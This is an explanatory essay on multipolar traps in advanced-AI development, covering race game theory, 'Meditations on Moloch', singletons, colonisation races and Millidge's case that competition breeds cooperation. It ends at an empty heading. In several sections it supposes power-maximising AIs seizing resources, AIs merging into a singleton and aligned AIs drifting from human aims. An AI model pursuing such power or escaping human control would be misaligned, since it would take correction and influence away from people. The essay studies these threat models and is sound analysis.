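# Multipolar traps: whether competition among many advanced-AI actors erodes safety and values

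## What a multipolar trap is

A multipolar trap is a situation in which several competitors each gain by sacrificing something they all value, so that all of them end up worse off. Arms races are the textbook case. Each country spends money on weapons that it would rather spend on schools or roads, and once its neighbours have done the same, it is no safer than before. Writers on artificial intelligence apply the idea to the companies and states competing to build more capable AI systems, and to the systems themselves, which may come to compete for customers, electricity and computing hardware. Many fear that advanced AI will make such traps harder to escape.

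### Two firms

Suppose two firms are developing the same kind of AI system. Each can be careful and test thoroughly before release, or be fast and skip most of the testing. Each outcome gets a score that reflects whatever the owners care about, including accidents. If both firms are careful, they get 6 each. If both are fast, they share the same market at a higher risk of accidents and get 3 each. If only one is fast, it takes most of the market and gets 8, while the careful firm gets 1.

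| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
| **A is fast** | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

Firm A does better by going fast, whatever firm B does. Going fast gets A 8 instead of 6 if B is careful, and 3 instead of 1 if B is fast. B faces the same numbers, so both go fast and get 3, although both would prefer the 6 they would get if both were careful. Neither firm has made a mistake, and neither has to be greedy or careless about safety, since the scores already include everything the owners care about.

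Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation tried it out on two colleagues in early 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). In a prisoner's dilemma, going fast alone scores higher than being careful together, which scores higher than going fast together, which scores higher than being careful alone. If the scores are ordered differently, the trap may vanish. For example, if two fast programmes led to a disaster worth 0 to each firm, a firm with a fast rival would do better to stay careful and score 1. The results of formal models of AI races depend largely on such details.

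Now suppose the firms play every year instead of once, with a probability *p* that each year will be followed by another (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls *p* the "shadow of the future"). B stays careful until A goes fast, then goes fast in every later year. If A stays careful, it can expect 6 + 6*p* + 6*p*² + …, or 6/(1 − *p*). If A goes fast, it gets 8 this year and 3 in every later year, for an expected total of 8 + 3*p*/(1 − *p*). Staying careful is at least as good for A whenever *p* is 0.4 or more. At *p* = 0.9, A can expect 60 from staying careful and 35 from going fast; at *p* = 0.2, the totals are 7.5 and 8.75.

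The same threshold holds if B plays tit for tat, which means B starts out careful and then copies A's last move. Tit for tat won both of the computer tournaments that made political scientist Robert Axelrod's work famous in the early 1980s, but it placed only fourteenth of fifty in a close replication about twenty years later.

Repetition makes care possible but doesn't guarantee it. If two firms each expect the other to go fast every year, both will keep going fast no matter how long the game lasts. The same can happen if both know which year is the last. Neither has future cooperation to protect in that year, so both go fast. Knowing this, they have no reason to hold back the year before, and so on back to the first year. Real people mostly ignore this reasoning until the final few rounds, but it matters for AI because some competitors may believe that a last round is coming. *AI Monotheism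 vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay on how power might be distributed among future AIs, traces much of the talk of an "AI race" to the assumption that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) can keep the lead permanently. A firm that believes this has little reason to care about its reputation in later rounds.

An agreement to be careful does not change any of the four scores if it is only a promise, but a fine for going fast does. Any fine above 2 makes care the better choice for each firm, whatever its rival does. With a fine of 3, for example, a firm with a careful rival gets 5 for going fast and 6 for being careful, while a firm with a fast rival gets 0 for going fast and 1 for being careful. Both firms then choose care, and nobody pays the fine. Each firm is 3 better off than it was without the fine, so both would vote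 for the rule. If inspectors notice only half of the violations, the fine has to exceed 4 to have the same effect.

### Meditations on Moloch

The best-known account of such traps is *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay that the American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander published online in July 2014. The title comes from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, in which Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice, stands for what is monstrous in modern civilisation. Alexander reads the poem as an answer to the question of who keeps things the way they are if everybody hates them, and the answer is nobody. Giving the system a demon's name highlights how little it resembles an agent with a plan. The old story also fits the trap, since Moloch's worshippers burned what they loved most in exchange for victory in war. The AI researchers El and Zou have since used the name in technical work, and a post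 on the blog Language Log, *"Moloch's bargain"?*, credits Alexander as their source.

Alexander gives fourteen examples. In one, a manufacturer would like to pay its sweatshop workers more but cannot, because a cheaper rival would take its business. In another, governments race to the bottom, each cutting taxes and regulation to attract firms because its rivals have done so or may. In the purest case, which is hypothetical, a few rats land on an island full of food and have time to make art. They breed until the island can feed no more of them. Some rats then give up art to spend the time looking for food. In each generation, slightly fewer of them die than of the rats that still make art, until no rat on the island makes art.

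The last four examples, including American higher education and the United States Congress, fit the pattern less closely. They are bad arrangements that nobody can change alone, and Alexander concedes that the competition in them is too weak to drive anyone down to subsistence.

The rats differ from the two firms in a way the essay does not dwell on. The firms choose what to do, and they can look ahead, make threats and sign agreements. Among the rats, art disappears without any rat choosing anything, because the artists leave fewer descendants. Foresight in an individual rat would not help much, since if it understood the whole process and kept painting, its neighbours would still outbreed it. This trap works through selection, which spreads the trait with the higher fitness. Fitness means how well a trait helps its bearer survive, grow or be copied, whether or not the trait is good.

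Selection does not always favour even what is good for the species, because it can remove protection against rare catastrophes. In a later essay, *Studies On Slack* (2020), Alexander imagines a planet where a solar flare strikes once in an eon and kills every animal without a magnetic shield. An animal with a shield needs 1 per cent more resources to live, so unshielded animals crowd out shielded ones between flares, and the next flare kills nearly everything.

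### Why the traps have not closed

If nothing had held this process back, people would already be living like the rats. Alexander names four things that have held it back and argues that technology will weaken each of them.

Spare resources, usually called slack, come first in the list. They let an actor pursue something other than survival and growth. When a dead whale sinks to the ocean floor, the animals that find it have more food than they can eat, and for a while they hardly need to compete. Alexander thinks people now live in such a period, because production has run far ahead of population. Slack can also allow improvements that total competition would prevent. *Studies On Slack* describes a species that could evolve eyes only in three steps. Each step requires the animal to eat 1 per cent more food, and none is useful until all three are complete. Under total competition, the animals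 with the first part die out and the species stays blind. Under somewhat weaker competition, a few of them survive long enough for the other parts to appear. With no competition, eyes would never spread, so the best amount lies in between. Copying threatens slack because a mind that runs on a computer, unlike slow-growing human populations, could multiply as fast as anyone could supply the hardware, until each copy earned only what it cost to run.

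Physical limits have also restrained competitors. A slave-owner who stops feeding the slaves soon gets less work out of them, so even a completely ruthless one has to keep them fed. Replacing workers with machines that need neither food nor sleep removes that limit.

The need to please other people also restrains competition. Alexander's example is an Ethiopian coffee plantation competing with others to survive. If its coffee gets too bad, Americans will stop buying it, and if its wages fall too far, the pickers will leave. Competition therefore serves customers and workers, but only while profit depends on pleasing them. Profit no longer depends on customers' welfare if a pesticide poisons them without their knowledge, or on workers' welfare if a robot picks coffee more cheaply than they do. If machines could do every job more cheaply, most people would be unable to sell their labour and,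 without wages, would have little to spend as customers. Politicians must similarly please voters, and Alexander expects better persuasion techniques to weaken that need too.

The remaining restraint is coordination, by which Alexander means agreements and a way to enforce them. Governments are the obvious example, but schools, guilds, religions and circles of friends also punish people who break the rules. Alexander grants that technology can help coordination as well as hinder it, since the internet makes it easier for people to organise. But Alexander is pessimistic because those who enforce an agreement must be stronger than those who want to break it, and nobody could enforce anything against a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than all of humanity.

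The argument about spare resources depends on minds that are cheap to copy, and the argument about customers and workers depends on machines that replace people almost completely. Technology in general provides neither. For example, a plantation with a tool that makes coffee pickers twice as productive still needs pickers. The forecast is therefore about one kind of technology, and whether it holds depends on how far AI replaces human work.

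An early reply, *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, objects instead that the essay is too gloomy because it appears to assume that people are 100 per cent selfish. The reply suggests that niceness would win even if they were 95 per cent selfish. The two-firm game gives this little support. If each firm counts its rival's score at 5 per cent of its own, going fast against a careful rival is worth 8.05 and staying careful is worth 6.3. The weight would have to reach 40 per cent before care became the better choice in a single meeting. In the repeated game, a 5 per cent weight lowers the chance of another round needed to sustain care from 40 to about 36 per cent, so a little kindness helps, but cooperation depends mostly on repetition and enforcement.

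### One authority or many

Alexander argues that only an authority without rivals could end multipolar traps for good. A government can stop its firms from poisoning a lake, but governments compete with one another too, and a country that withdrew from this competition would still have to face foreign armies and foreign trade. Alexander calls the authority without rivals a gardener and hopes it will be a superintelligence with human values that improves itself too quickly for any competitor to catch up.

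In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory. Its opposite is a multipolar world, in which power is spread over multiple independent actors. These may be a handful of states or companies, or trillions of AIs.

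Bostrom's concept is broader than Alexander's gardener. It includes a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, and even a moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else. Any of these could solve global coordination problems, by halting arms races or by changing which traits have the highest fitness when selection is leading to a terrible outcome.

The drawback of a singleton is that everything depends on one authority. Bostrom observes that when a single state ruins its economy, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it or intervene, and reformers can copy better-run countries. None of this would happen under a bad singleton. Alexander also sees the danger, and describes the choice between having a central authority and not having one as a trade-off between tyranny and failure to coordinate.

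The remedy may also be unavailable. For one AI to leave all others behind, it must double its abilities in much less time than its nearest rival needs to catch up. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* notes that training a new model commonly takes three to six months, which leaves time for very few rounds of self-improvement if the rival is only months behind. The essay therefore leans weakly toward the view that no AI will pull far ahead, though it allows that an AI that could learn without retraining might improve much faster.

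### Three different losses

In the two-firm game, "worse off" meant only a lower payoff. In the debate about AI, it has at least three meanings, and an argument that establishes one may not support the others.

The game is about safety during development. Firms or states test less to keep up, and people suffer from accidents, misuse, or a system that pursues aims its makers never intended. This harm happens while people are still building the systems and could decide to build them differently.

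Human influence can shrink afterwards even if every AI is safe and does exactly what its owner asks. A company whose managers check each decision will be slower than one whose managers do not, and the same is true of ministries and armies, so each has a reason to hand a little more decision-making to AI. People may end up with no paid work to withhold and no decisions left to make. The robot on the coffee plantation, which works properly, is an example of this.

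A future with little of value in it is a different outcome from one in which people lose their influence. People might lose their influence to successors who led rich and happy lives, and not everyone would call that a catastrophe. They might also keep formal control of a world in which every spare resource went into growth and defence. Alexander describes an extreme case, drawing on an idea from Bostrom. If beings without consciousness worked more cheaply, competition could eliminate consciousness too, leaving nobody for whom anything could go well or badly. A separate question is whether good values would lose such a contest through bad luck or because being good is itself a handicap.

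The distinction matters because the same circumstance can reduce one of these losses while increasing the other. Safety and speed conflict most when competitors expect a singleton, because coming second then means losing everything. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* argues that if many AIs of similar power are the likelier outcome, a firm that falls a few months behind loses only some market share, and developers can learn from the failures of early systems. But in a world of many AIs, systems that devote part of their effort to helping people may expand more slowly than systems that do not. A singleton like Alexander's gardener would therefore protect influence and values in the long run, but the race to build it could greatly reduce safety.

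One counterargument to these fears is that competition disciplines competitors and keeps them diverse. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), a talk about a future with very many AIs, traces human kindness and friendship to hard competition, in which groups that cooperate defeat individuals who do not. It also points to plankton, which compete fiercely for sunlight without any one species ever displacing all the others. Competition can also protect people directly, because a firm or state that treats them badly may lose them to a better one.

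## The argument that competition selects against good values

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, gives two reasons to distrust what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution will keep producing things like consciousness, language and friendship without anyone planning them. First, past success may have depended heavily on luck. If life died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it began, any creatures able to reflect on their history would live on the remaining 0.1 per cent, and they would see a long record of progress. Second, even if intelligent life was almost bound to appear, the conditions that rewarded its better traits may not last.

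### Minds without leisure

Bostrom develops the worry about changing conditions with two scenarios. In one, people copy their minds into computers, and these software minds can rent skills instead of having them. A mind that rents an arithmetic module no longer needs to know arithmetic. Later it rents modules for language and for decisions about its own life. Minds that prefer to do these things themselves, like people who knit their own cardigans, are less efficient than their rivals and gradually lose ground. The result may be the world without consciousness that Alexander took from Bostrom, an economy far richer than today's in which modules trade with one another. Bostrom objects to the absence of feeling in such a world, not to minds being made of silicon.

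In the other scenario the workers remain conscious, but the fittest are those who never stop working. Humour, art, sport and friendship disappear, and life consists of dull tasks that improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

Neither scenario is a prediction. The modules would have to fit together, and Bostrom admits that they may not. If a mathematics module works well only with a language module tailored to it, the most efficient unit might be about the size of a human mind. Play might also survive because it is useful as a signal. Biologists explain the peacock's tail as a signal that is hard to fake, since only a fit bird can sustain one, and human dancing and wit may work in a similar way. Bostrom doubts that this usefulness will protect them. Much display serves courtship, which minds that reproduce by copying do not need. Lenders already judge wealth by bank statements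 rather than expensive watches, and if auditors could inspect a mind directly, display would be an inefficient way to prove its qualities. The displays that survived might also be worthless in themselves, like the Kwakiutl potlatches of the American Northwest, at which rival chiefs destroyed large amounts of property.

Both scenarios assume, like the island of rats, that those who spend resources on anything but growth lose to those who spend only on growth. The losers may die out, as the artists did, or they may live on undisturbed while their share of the world shrinks towards zero. Bostrom regards even that milder outcome as a disaster, because the growing agents would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported worthwhile lives.

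Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* uses the spread of farming as its main historical example. Early farmers were worse nourished and more often ill than hunter-gatherers, but a given area of land fed more of them, so they tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, and after thousands of years nearly everyone was a farmer, although most people would probably not have chosen it. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition leads to an outcome almost nobody would have chosen. The example supports the claim that competition can override what people want, but it does not show that the results stay bad, since the richest and healthiest societies in history descend from those farmers.

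### Labour, values and agreements

Even if AI eventually does every job better and more cheaply than people, human values need not lose out along with human labour. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between labour, the values that direct it and the thing valued. When a town hires engineers to build a flood wall, the engineers supply the labour, the townspeople's wishes direct it, and the town is what they value. AIs could likewise do all the work, including trading and fighting, for people who do none.

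Those AIs would have to be aligned, meaning they pursue what the people they serve intend or value. If alignment makes a system slower or more expensive, careless developers gain an advantage. The philosophical argument is about the possibility that good values are a disadvantage because of their content, even if alignment doesn't make a system slower or more expensive.

Negative-sum competition, such as the race between the two firms, hurts good and bad values alike. Everyone ends up worse off than they need to be, so everyone has a reason to sign an enforceable agreement. Technology may make such agreements easier. Assadi discusses robots that two rivals build together to enforce a treaty, and AIs that show each other their code to prove they will keep their word, but is not convinced that either would work. A large neural network may be no more transparent to itself than a brain is to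 its owner, and jointly written software can hide tricks. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to corrupt a program for inspecting nuclear warheads in a way that expert readers would miss. The winning entry accepted objects with very little fissile material, so a state could have claimed credit for dismantling warheads it had kept.

Agreement doesn't help when one side prefers the bad outcome. Suppose firm B's owners care only about growth, and score a race between two fast firms at 7 instead of 3. B would have voted for a fine on going fast under the old scores, but now it prefers the race to mutual care, which it scores at 6. A has nothing to offer B unless it pays B to slow down. *Meditations on Moloch* does little to distinguish this situation from the ordinary trap, although agreeing to a fine would solve only the ordinary trap.

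### The strategy-stealing assumption

Agents with good values might still keep their share of influence by copying their competitors' strategies. The usual version of this idea is the AI researcher Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that for any strategy an AI with other aims might use to gain influence over the long-run future, people with a similar share of resources have a matching strategy that would gain them about as much. Money, factories and computers are useful for almost any purpose, so an AI that wants only paperclips and a group that wants happy lives would invest, trade and arm themselves in the same way, and differ only in what they finally made. Under this assumption, a group that started with 99 per cent of the world's resources should finish with about 99 per cent.

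Someone who loves music can compete with tireless workers by working just as hard now and playing later. But if competition never eases, they will never get to play. Bostrom notes that some agents might survive only by permanently suppressing their better inclinations.

Imitation may also be impossible or not worthwhile. An agent that refuses to lie, steal or break promises cannot copy a rival's fraud. How much it loses by refusing depends on how often fraud is profitable, and a reputation for honesty brings some benefit of its own.

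The case is harder if the winning strategy is itself harmful. The most productive economy might run on billions of suffering workers, or the most effective state might be a tyranny. Someone who cares about suffering can copy these arrangements only by causing suffering, while an indifferent rival gives up nothing by adopting them. Liberal democracies have competed well over the past hundred years, but that is a short period covering only a few political systems, and in all of them the state needed people to work and fight.

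People who want biological humans to survive must also protect bodies that need air, food and a narrow range of temperatures. A rival with no humans to protect can threaten them and has nothing comparable to lose. An agent that cares what its successors will want also has to check each new copy or design, while one that welcomes any powerful successor can skip the checks. Some values may also be easier to persuade people to adopt than others, and those values would spread even if their holders' wealth grew no faster than anyone else's.

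Each handicap counts only against a rival that does not share it, and the paperclip AI might also need to keep promises and check its successors. Some possible set of values probably has an edge over all others, so the assumption is almost certainly false if it has to hold against every conceivable rival. The more important question is whether companies, states and evolving software will produce such a rival. Power-maximising values, which treat growth and control of resources as the final goal, are the most worrying candidates because selection can reach them by small steps. An agent that comes to want growth for its own sake has a slight advantage over one that treats it as a chore. Carlsmith calls agents with fully power-maximising values "locusts".

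Even equal footing would not guarantee a good future. *Should we expect the future to be good?* disputes an optimistic argument Christiano made in 2013. It questions whether people with our values will gain more than their share of influence, and whether they would make the future go well if they did. It concludes that nobody has a principled way to put a precise probability on a good future.

### The colonisation race

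The standard example of an advantage that good agents would not want to copy comes from space settlement. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Hanson (1998) assumes that nobody can enforce ownership of an unsettled star system, so whoever arrives first keeps it. He also assumes that colonists differ in what they want, or that their values can change, and that the process lasts long enough for selection to determine which colonists are at the frontier.

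A colony grows for a while and then launches *N* seeds, most of which perish on the way. If one in *A* arrives, each colony has *N*/*A* daughter colonies on average. When this ratio is above 1 at the front, the colonies there have resources to spare, and one that uses them for faster ships or an earlier launch will pull ahead while still replacing itself. Its descendants become the new front. This continues until *N*/*A* falls to 1 and the leading colonies move at the highest average speed they can sustain, with nothing left over for any other purpose. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

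Suppose that burning up a galaxy makes the journey to the next one 1 per cent faster. Locusts would gladly do it. Settlers could keep pace only by destroying the galaxy they wanted to live in, and even the paperclip AI would rather not burn it. The settlers and the paperclip AI could agree to go slowly, but the locusts would refuse.

It is uncertain how much would burn. Hanson acknowledges that he gives little attention to slower waves of settlers with different preferences, who might use the trunks, or to property rights and other coordination among colonies. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe fast, points out that Hanson's colonists travel short distances, so many generations pass and selection has time to act. Settlement by long-range probes involves few generations, so selection has less opportunity to act.

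Settlers could also race first and build good lives afterwards, an argument that Assadi traces to the researcher Carl Shulman. An instruction to build good lives after the race would take very little of a probe's memory. If it slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, the probe would be a hundredth of a light year behind after a journey of 10 billion light years, and a single collision could matter more.

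Over a long enough contest, though, even a small advantage is decisive. Suppose a group holds 1 per cent of all resources and gains 1 per cent on everyone else in each period. The ratio of its holdings to theirs starts at 1/99 and stands at 1.01<sup>*n*</sup>/99 after *n* periods. The group owns half of everything when that ratio reaches 1, which takes

*n* = ln 99 / ln 1.01 ≈ 462 periods.

After another 462 periods, the group owns 99 per cent. If a period is a year, the group takes 462 years to reach half, which is slower than the rise of most empires. If a period is a day, which is conceivable for software that copies itself, it reaches half in about fifteen months. With an advantage of 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the 462 periods become about 4,600, but the outcome is the same.

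The calculation assumes that growth can continue, but because the universe is expanding, any probe can reach only a limited number of galaxies. If every reachable galaxy has an owner after 100 periods, the group in the example holds 2.7 per cent. After that, it can grow only by taking from others.

The outcome then depends on the balance between attack and defence. If a small garrison can hold a galaxy against a much larger force, shares stay roughly the same. Assadi suggests a parallel with the Andaman Islanders, who could keep hunting and gathering as long as farmers lacked the ships to reach them. Distance and the resources needed for travel favour defenders in space too, but the most efficient structures there might be large and easy to hit, and nobody has any experience of such wars. If the balance favours attackers, locusts gain another advantage, because they are willing to put all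 their resources into weapons and their neighbours would have to match them.

### Whether values will stay subject to selection

Selection needs variation, and advanced AI might end variation in values. Human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. Assadi points out that AI systems need not age, could store complicated values with digital error correction, and could restore earlier versions of themselves if their goals drifted. A civilisation run by such systems could keep the values it started with. If the systems could also copy any rival's strategy, values would no longer affect who won.

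Bostrom doubts that accurate copying is enough to keep minds from changing. It prevents random errors, but a mind can also change as it learns, gains new abilities or combines its modules with those of others. A society that ruled out all such changes would have to ban most experiments, and Bostrom thinks such a static world would be undesirable in itself.

Preserving its values may also put an agent at a competitive disadvantage. Advanced agents will keep designing successors more capable than themselves, and radically new designs are the hardest to check for unwanted changes in values. An agent that insists on successors with exactly its own values must go slowly or reject some of the best designs, while a less particular agent can adopt them at once. Similarly, countries that readily founded colonies lost control of many of them, but some of those countries spread their languages and laws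 across continents. Selection also works against too much change, because an agent whose successors are nothing like it has not really reproduced. Selection would then favour some intermediate degree of faithfulness, which might well be too low to preserve human values through a long series of redesigns.

If competing AIs can't reliably pass their values on to their successors, then any plan in which AIs compete for a long time on humanity's behalf and hand over their gains at the end would fail. But an AI devoted to making paperclips would have just as much trouble passing on its goal. Continued selection therefore lowers the chance of permanent human control, but also the chance that one arbitrary goal will take over the universe.

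### What a power-maximising world would contain

Locusts would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and outwit one another, so their world would contain a great deal of intelligence and growing knowledge. Whether it contained anything else of value would depend on how closely good things are linked to the things that help locusts compete.

Consciousness is the most important case. It may come with any mind that can model itself and its surroundings. If so, competition could not eliminate it, contrary to Bostrom's fear, but nobody knows whether this is true. Pleasure might come with getting what one wants, though this is more doubtful. Efficient machines are not always beautiful, so selecting for efficiency does not guarantee beauty. Cooperation benefits equals, but that gives them no reason to be kind to the weak, even if *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* is right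 to trace human friendship to competition. A locust world might at least be varied, with new strategies constantly displacing old ones. In that respect it would be more like wild nature, which contains plenty of suffering, than like a universe of paperclips.

The general reason for pessimism is that traits found together under weak selection tend to separate under strong selection for one of them. Carlsmith thinks a locust world might be tolerable, but that the chance of it being very bad is too high to let competition run unchecked.

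### The danger in the remedy

Bostrom argues that preventing growth-maximising agents from arising would not be a complete solution, since some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure if they could. A tax on users of rented modules might do better if it subsidised conscious minds. The economy would still use modules where they help most, and conscious minds would keep a niche in which they were the fittest.

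Bostrom gives three reasons not to count on people who value conscious life to pay for its survival without being taxed. Stronger rivals could rob them, and their descendants could stop caring. Each person also has a reason to leave the expense to others, since everyone who wants conscious life to continue benefits no matter who pays.

A single country with such a tax would fall behind countries without one, and a government that foresaw this might drop the tax before that happened. Bostrom therefore concludes, as Alexander later did, that the task needs a singleton, and warns that an oppressive one could be permanent. To explain why it might last, Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that rulers with no rivals to fall behind could follow the easy rule "avoid all change".

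Besides a singleton, Assadi names two ways to avoid an evolutionary future: strong agreements among many powers and a strong advantage for defence. If such a future is certain when all three are missing, its probability is at least the chance that no world government forms, multiplied by the chance that agreements then fail and the chance that defence is then weak. Chances of 80, 70 and 50 per cent give 28 per cent, leaving aside the possibility that humanity first dies out or loses control to AI. Chances of 20 per cent at every step give less than 1 per cent. Such low figures are hard to defend for all three, because rivals who could not form a government would probably struggle to keep treaties as well.

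Carlsmith accepts that the best futures probably need some limits on competition, at least to keep locusts from growing powerful, but he finds the prospect frightening. An authority enforcing these limits could easily come to suppress every newcomer that might one day outgrow it, which would also hinder learning and discovery. How much control it needed would depend on how many kinds of agent have an advantage over good ones. If only locusts do, banning their creation might be enough, and everyone else could go on competing and bargaining. If every agent that reflects less or cares less about its successors also has an advantage, the authority would have to police growth, reproduction and research in general.

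## The argument that competition produces cooperation and diversity

Competition needs fewer limits if it tends to produce good values by itself. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that it can do so in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, the published version of a keynote at a San Diego workshop in December 2025. Humans evolved under Malthusian competition, in which a population grows until its members can only just stay alive, yet they developed kindness, love and a sense of justice. The argument starts from this puzzle, since Alexander's reasoning implies that such competition should have stripped away everything except fitness.

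### Where kindness comes from

Millidge argues that kindness arose because cooperative groups did better than lone individuals. Friendship and affection hold such groups together. Anger makes people punish cheats, and envy stops anyone from becoming powerful enough to ignore everyone else. Many other mammals have similar drives. Human societies later turned these drives into ideas such as duty and justice, which each generation teaches the next. Language models have learned these ideas from human writing, so Millidge expects aligning AI with them to be easier than aligning it with the human brain's reward system.

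Cheats complicate this argument because they benefit from the group's help without giving any. Suppose two groups have 100 members each, with 80 helpers in one and 20 in the other. Each member has one child plus twice the group's share of helpers, but helpers have 0.2 fewer children because of the effort of helping. In the first group, helpers average 2.4 children and cheats 2.6; in the second, they average 1.2 and 1.4. The share of helpers falls in both groups, from 80 to 79 per cent and from 20 to 18 per cent. But their share of the two groups combined rises from 50 to 57 per cent, because the more helpful group grows much faster. If the groups never mix or replace one another, cheats eventually take over each group. If helpers can punish cheats with little loss to themselves, and each cheat loses more than 0.2 children as a result, helpers spread within the groups as well.

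Alexander credits slack with much of what people value. Millidge replies that slack mostly produces random drift, and that most random changes to a well-adapted creature make it worse without making it nicer. This is hard to reconcile with the example in *Studies On Slack* of eyes that evolve only when competition eases a little, but it does undermine the assumption that good traits always depend on slack.

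Human history shows that competition can produce kindness, but it doesn't show that it usually does. One participant in the online discussion of Millidge's talk suggests that evolution could have given another tool-using species social instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. In another reply, a participant accepts the narrower claim that competition has produced goodness in humans but does not do so reliably.

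### Why one species does not take over

Alexander's argument also seems to predict uniformity, since the fittest type should replace all others. Plankton are hard to reconcile with that prediction, because they remain diverse in water that is much the same everywhere. Millidge gives several reasons why diversity persists. Improving a single ability usually brings smaller and smaller gains. An organism also has a limited energy budget, so any energy it spends on armour is unavailable for speed, which favours specialists. And every new species creates openings for others, for example by being food for them.

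Selection is frequency-dependent when a trait's fitness depends on how common the trait is. If a species becomes common, its enemies and rivals gain by specialising against it, and its advantage shrinks. Rare species escape this pressure. The effect can stop one group from taking over. A group with a constant 1 per cent advantage eventually owns everything, as long as growth can continue. Suppose instead that the advantage starts at 1 per cent when the group is tiny and falls by 0.05 percentage points for each percentage point of the total it holds. The advantage disappears when the group holds 20 per cent, and its share stays there.

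Agents that can plan ahead may stop a leader sooner by forming alliances. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* compares the situation to strategy games such as *Civilization*, in which a larger empire grows faster because it has more land, science and soldiers. A good player who gets ahead of computer opponents usually stays ahead, but human opponents see the danger and join forces. An AI that could beat any single rival might likewise lose to several at once. These games often end with two evenly matched blocs in permanent war, which preserves variety but is also an arms race. Millidge suggests that AIs could instead divide the universe in proportion to their power, since they may care about things other than being ahead.

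However, competitors can use different methods and still share the same aim. Plankton species live in many different ways, but all of them turn the resources they can get into more plankton. Their diversity counters the fear that one design will fill the universe, but many different designs could still share power-maximising values.

### The conditions for cooperative values

Millidge lists six conditions under which cooperative values evolve: roughly equal power, gains from trade, the ability to punish cheating, memory and reputation, communication, and limited computing power. AIs that can copy, merge with and inspect one another would meet some of these conditions better than people do and others worse.

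Power has to be equal enough for a group to restrain its strongest member. One AI can still be stronger than any other, as long as it isn't stronger than all the others combined. Copying makes this condition harder to meet. A person who gets rich is still one person, but an AI that acquires more chips can run more copies of itself, which then try to acquire more chips. A participant in the discussion of Millidge's talk compares this to zombies making more zombies.

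Gains from trade depend on what the agents want. People want many things at different times, so they can usually find something to exchange. An AI that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staplers may help each other mine metal, but they will still disagree about who gets it.

AIs have an advantage over people in memory and communication. Millidge notes that people forget bad behaviour after sixty years, while AIs could keep a record of everyone's conduct forever. An AI that does not age can also expect more future rounds, which in the two-firm game means a *p* closer to 1. AIs could also share their internal states directly, without putting them into words. But a reputation is useful only if it stays with its owner, and an AI with a bad record could start again as a copy with a new name unless others could trace the copy's origin.

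If AIs could read one another's code and internal states, cheating would become harder, although Assadi doubts that such inspection would be reliable. Much of human morality exists to prevent cheating, so loyalty, honour and anger at cheats would lose their purpose if perfect inspection made cheating impossible. Millidge thinks this might be good.

The condition about computing power rests on a similar idea. Millidge regards rules like "thou shalt not steal" as shortcuts for people who cannot work out whether each theft would benefit them. A sufficiently powerful AI could work this out, and would cooperate for exactly as long as cooperation benefited it. Such AIs might trade and build something like a civilisation without having any values in the sense moral philosophers mean.

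One critic in the discussion replies that an agent doesn't need great intelligence to drop a rule that has stopped being useful. Children learn to ask their parents for lifts, and stop asking when they no longer need them. Friendship is different because evolution made people care about their friends for their own sake, so they go on caring when a friend is no longer useful. If AIs learn to cooperate only because it is useful, they will stop when it no longer is, even if their computing power is limited. This is a serious problem for Millidge's argument, because competition could then produce a great deal of cooperation without producing friendship.

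### How merging could lead back to a singleton

AIs that cooperate much better than people might stop being separate competitors. Millidge asks why ancient Egypt did not conquer the world, when conquered land pays for more soldiers. The answer is that a pharaoh had to rely on generals who might want the throne and officials who might keep the taxes. An AI could instead send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. If disloyalty and poor communication no longer limited size, AIs might combine into much larger minds, as single cells once combined into animals.

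Each AI that joined would strengthen the large mind and weaken the position of outsiders, until joining was better for everyone than staying out. A singleton has no rivals to break it up, so Millidge expects one to become more likely over time. This is a problem for the hope that alliances will keep any one AI from taking over, because a coalition formed to stop the leader could itself merge into a singleton.

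Millidge expects such a singleton to have broader values than one built around a single goal, because minds would join only if it offered them something. In a commenter's example, a mind that cares about staples and has 1 per cent of the bargaining power might merge with one that cares about paperclips. The merged mind would give staples 1 per cent of the weight and paperclips 99 per cent, and both original minds could be better off than if they had stayed separate. By the same reasoning, people with no bargaining power would get no weight.

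Merging may also remain temporary or incomplete. The cells of slime moulds come together to reproduce and then separate again, and minds might do the same. Distance also limits merging. Light takes minutes to cross a structure built around the sun, so a mind of that size might have one thought every few minutes. Between stars, a single exchange would take years. Distant parts would have to act alone, and some might start to multiply for their own benefit, which Millidge compares to cancer.

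### Cooperation without people

A participant in the discussion of Millidge's talk objects that even if AIs develop trust, affection and play, these need not extend to humans, or to machines capable of enjoying them. Corporations have reputations and keep agreements, which is useful, but the participant does not care about a corporation for its own sake and thinks a world of nothing but corporations would be dead. Another participant says that competition produced kindness among humans of similar power, but that our treatment of other animals is less encouraging. Millidge's own condition of roughly equal power supports this objection, since humans may end up much weaker than AIs.

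Millidge admits to having no good answer but suggests that developers could align as many AIs as possible, so that the aligned majority could unite against the rest. The aligned AIs could have different values as long as those values overlap in ways that are good for people. Humans might also join the AIs' society through brain-computer interfaces. But the majority would protect people only while it stayed aligned, and in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* Millidge warns that it may not, because AIs will keep learning from one another and even random changes in their opinions would mostly lead away from what humans want.

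### A little unselfishness

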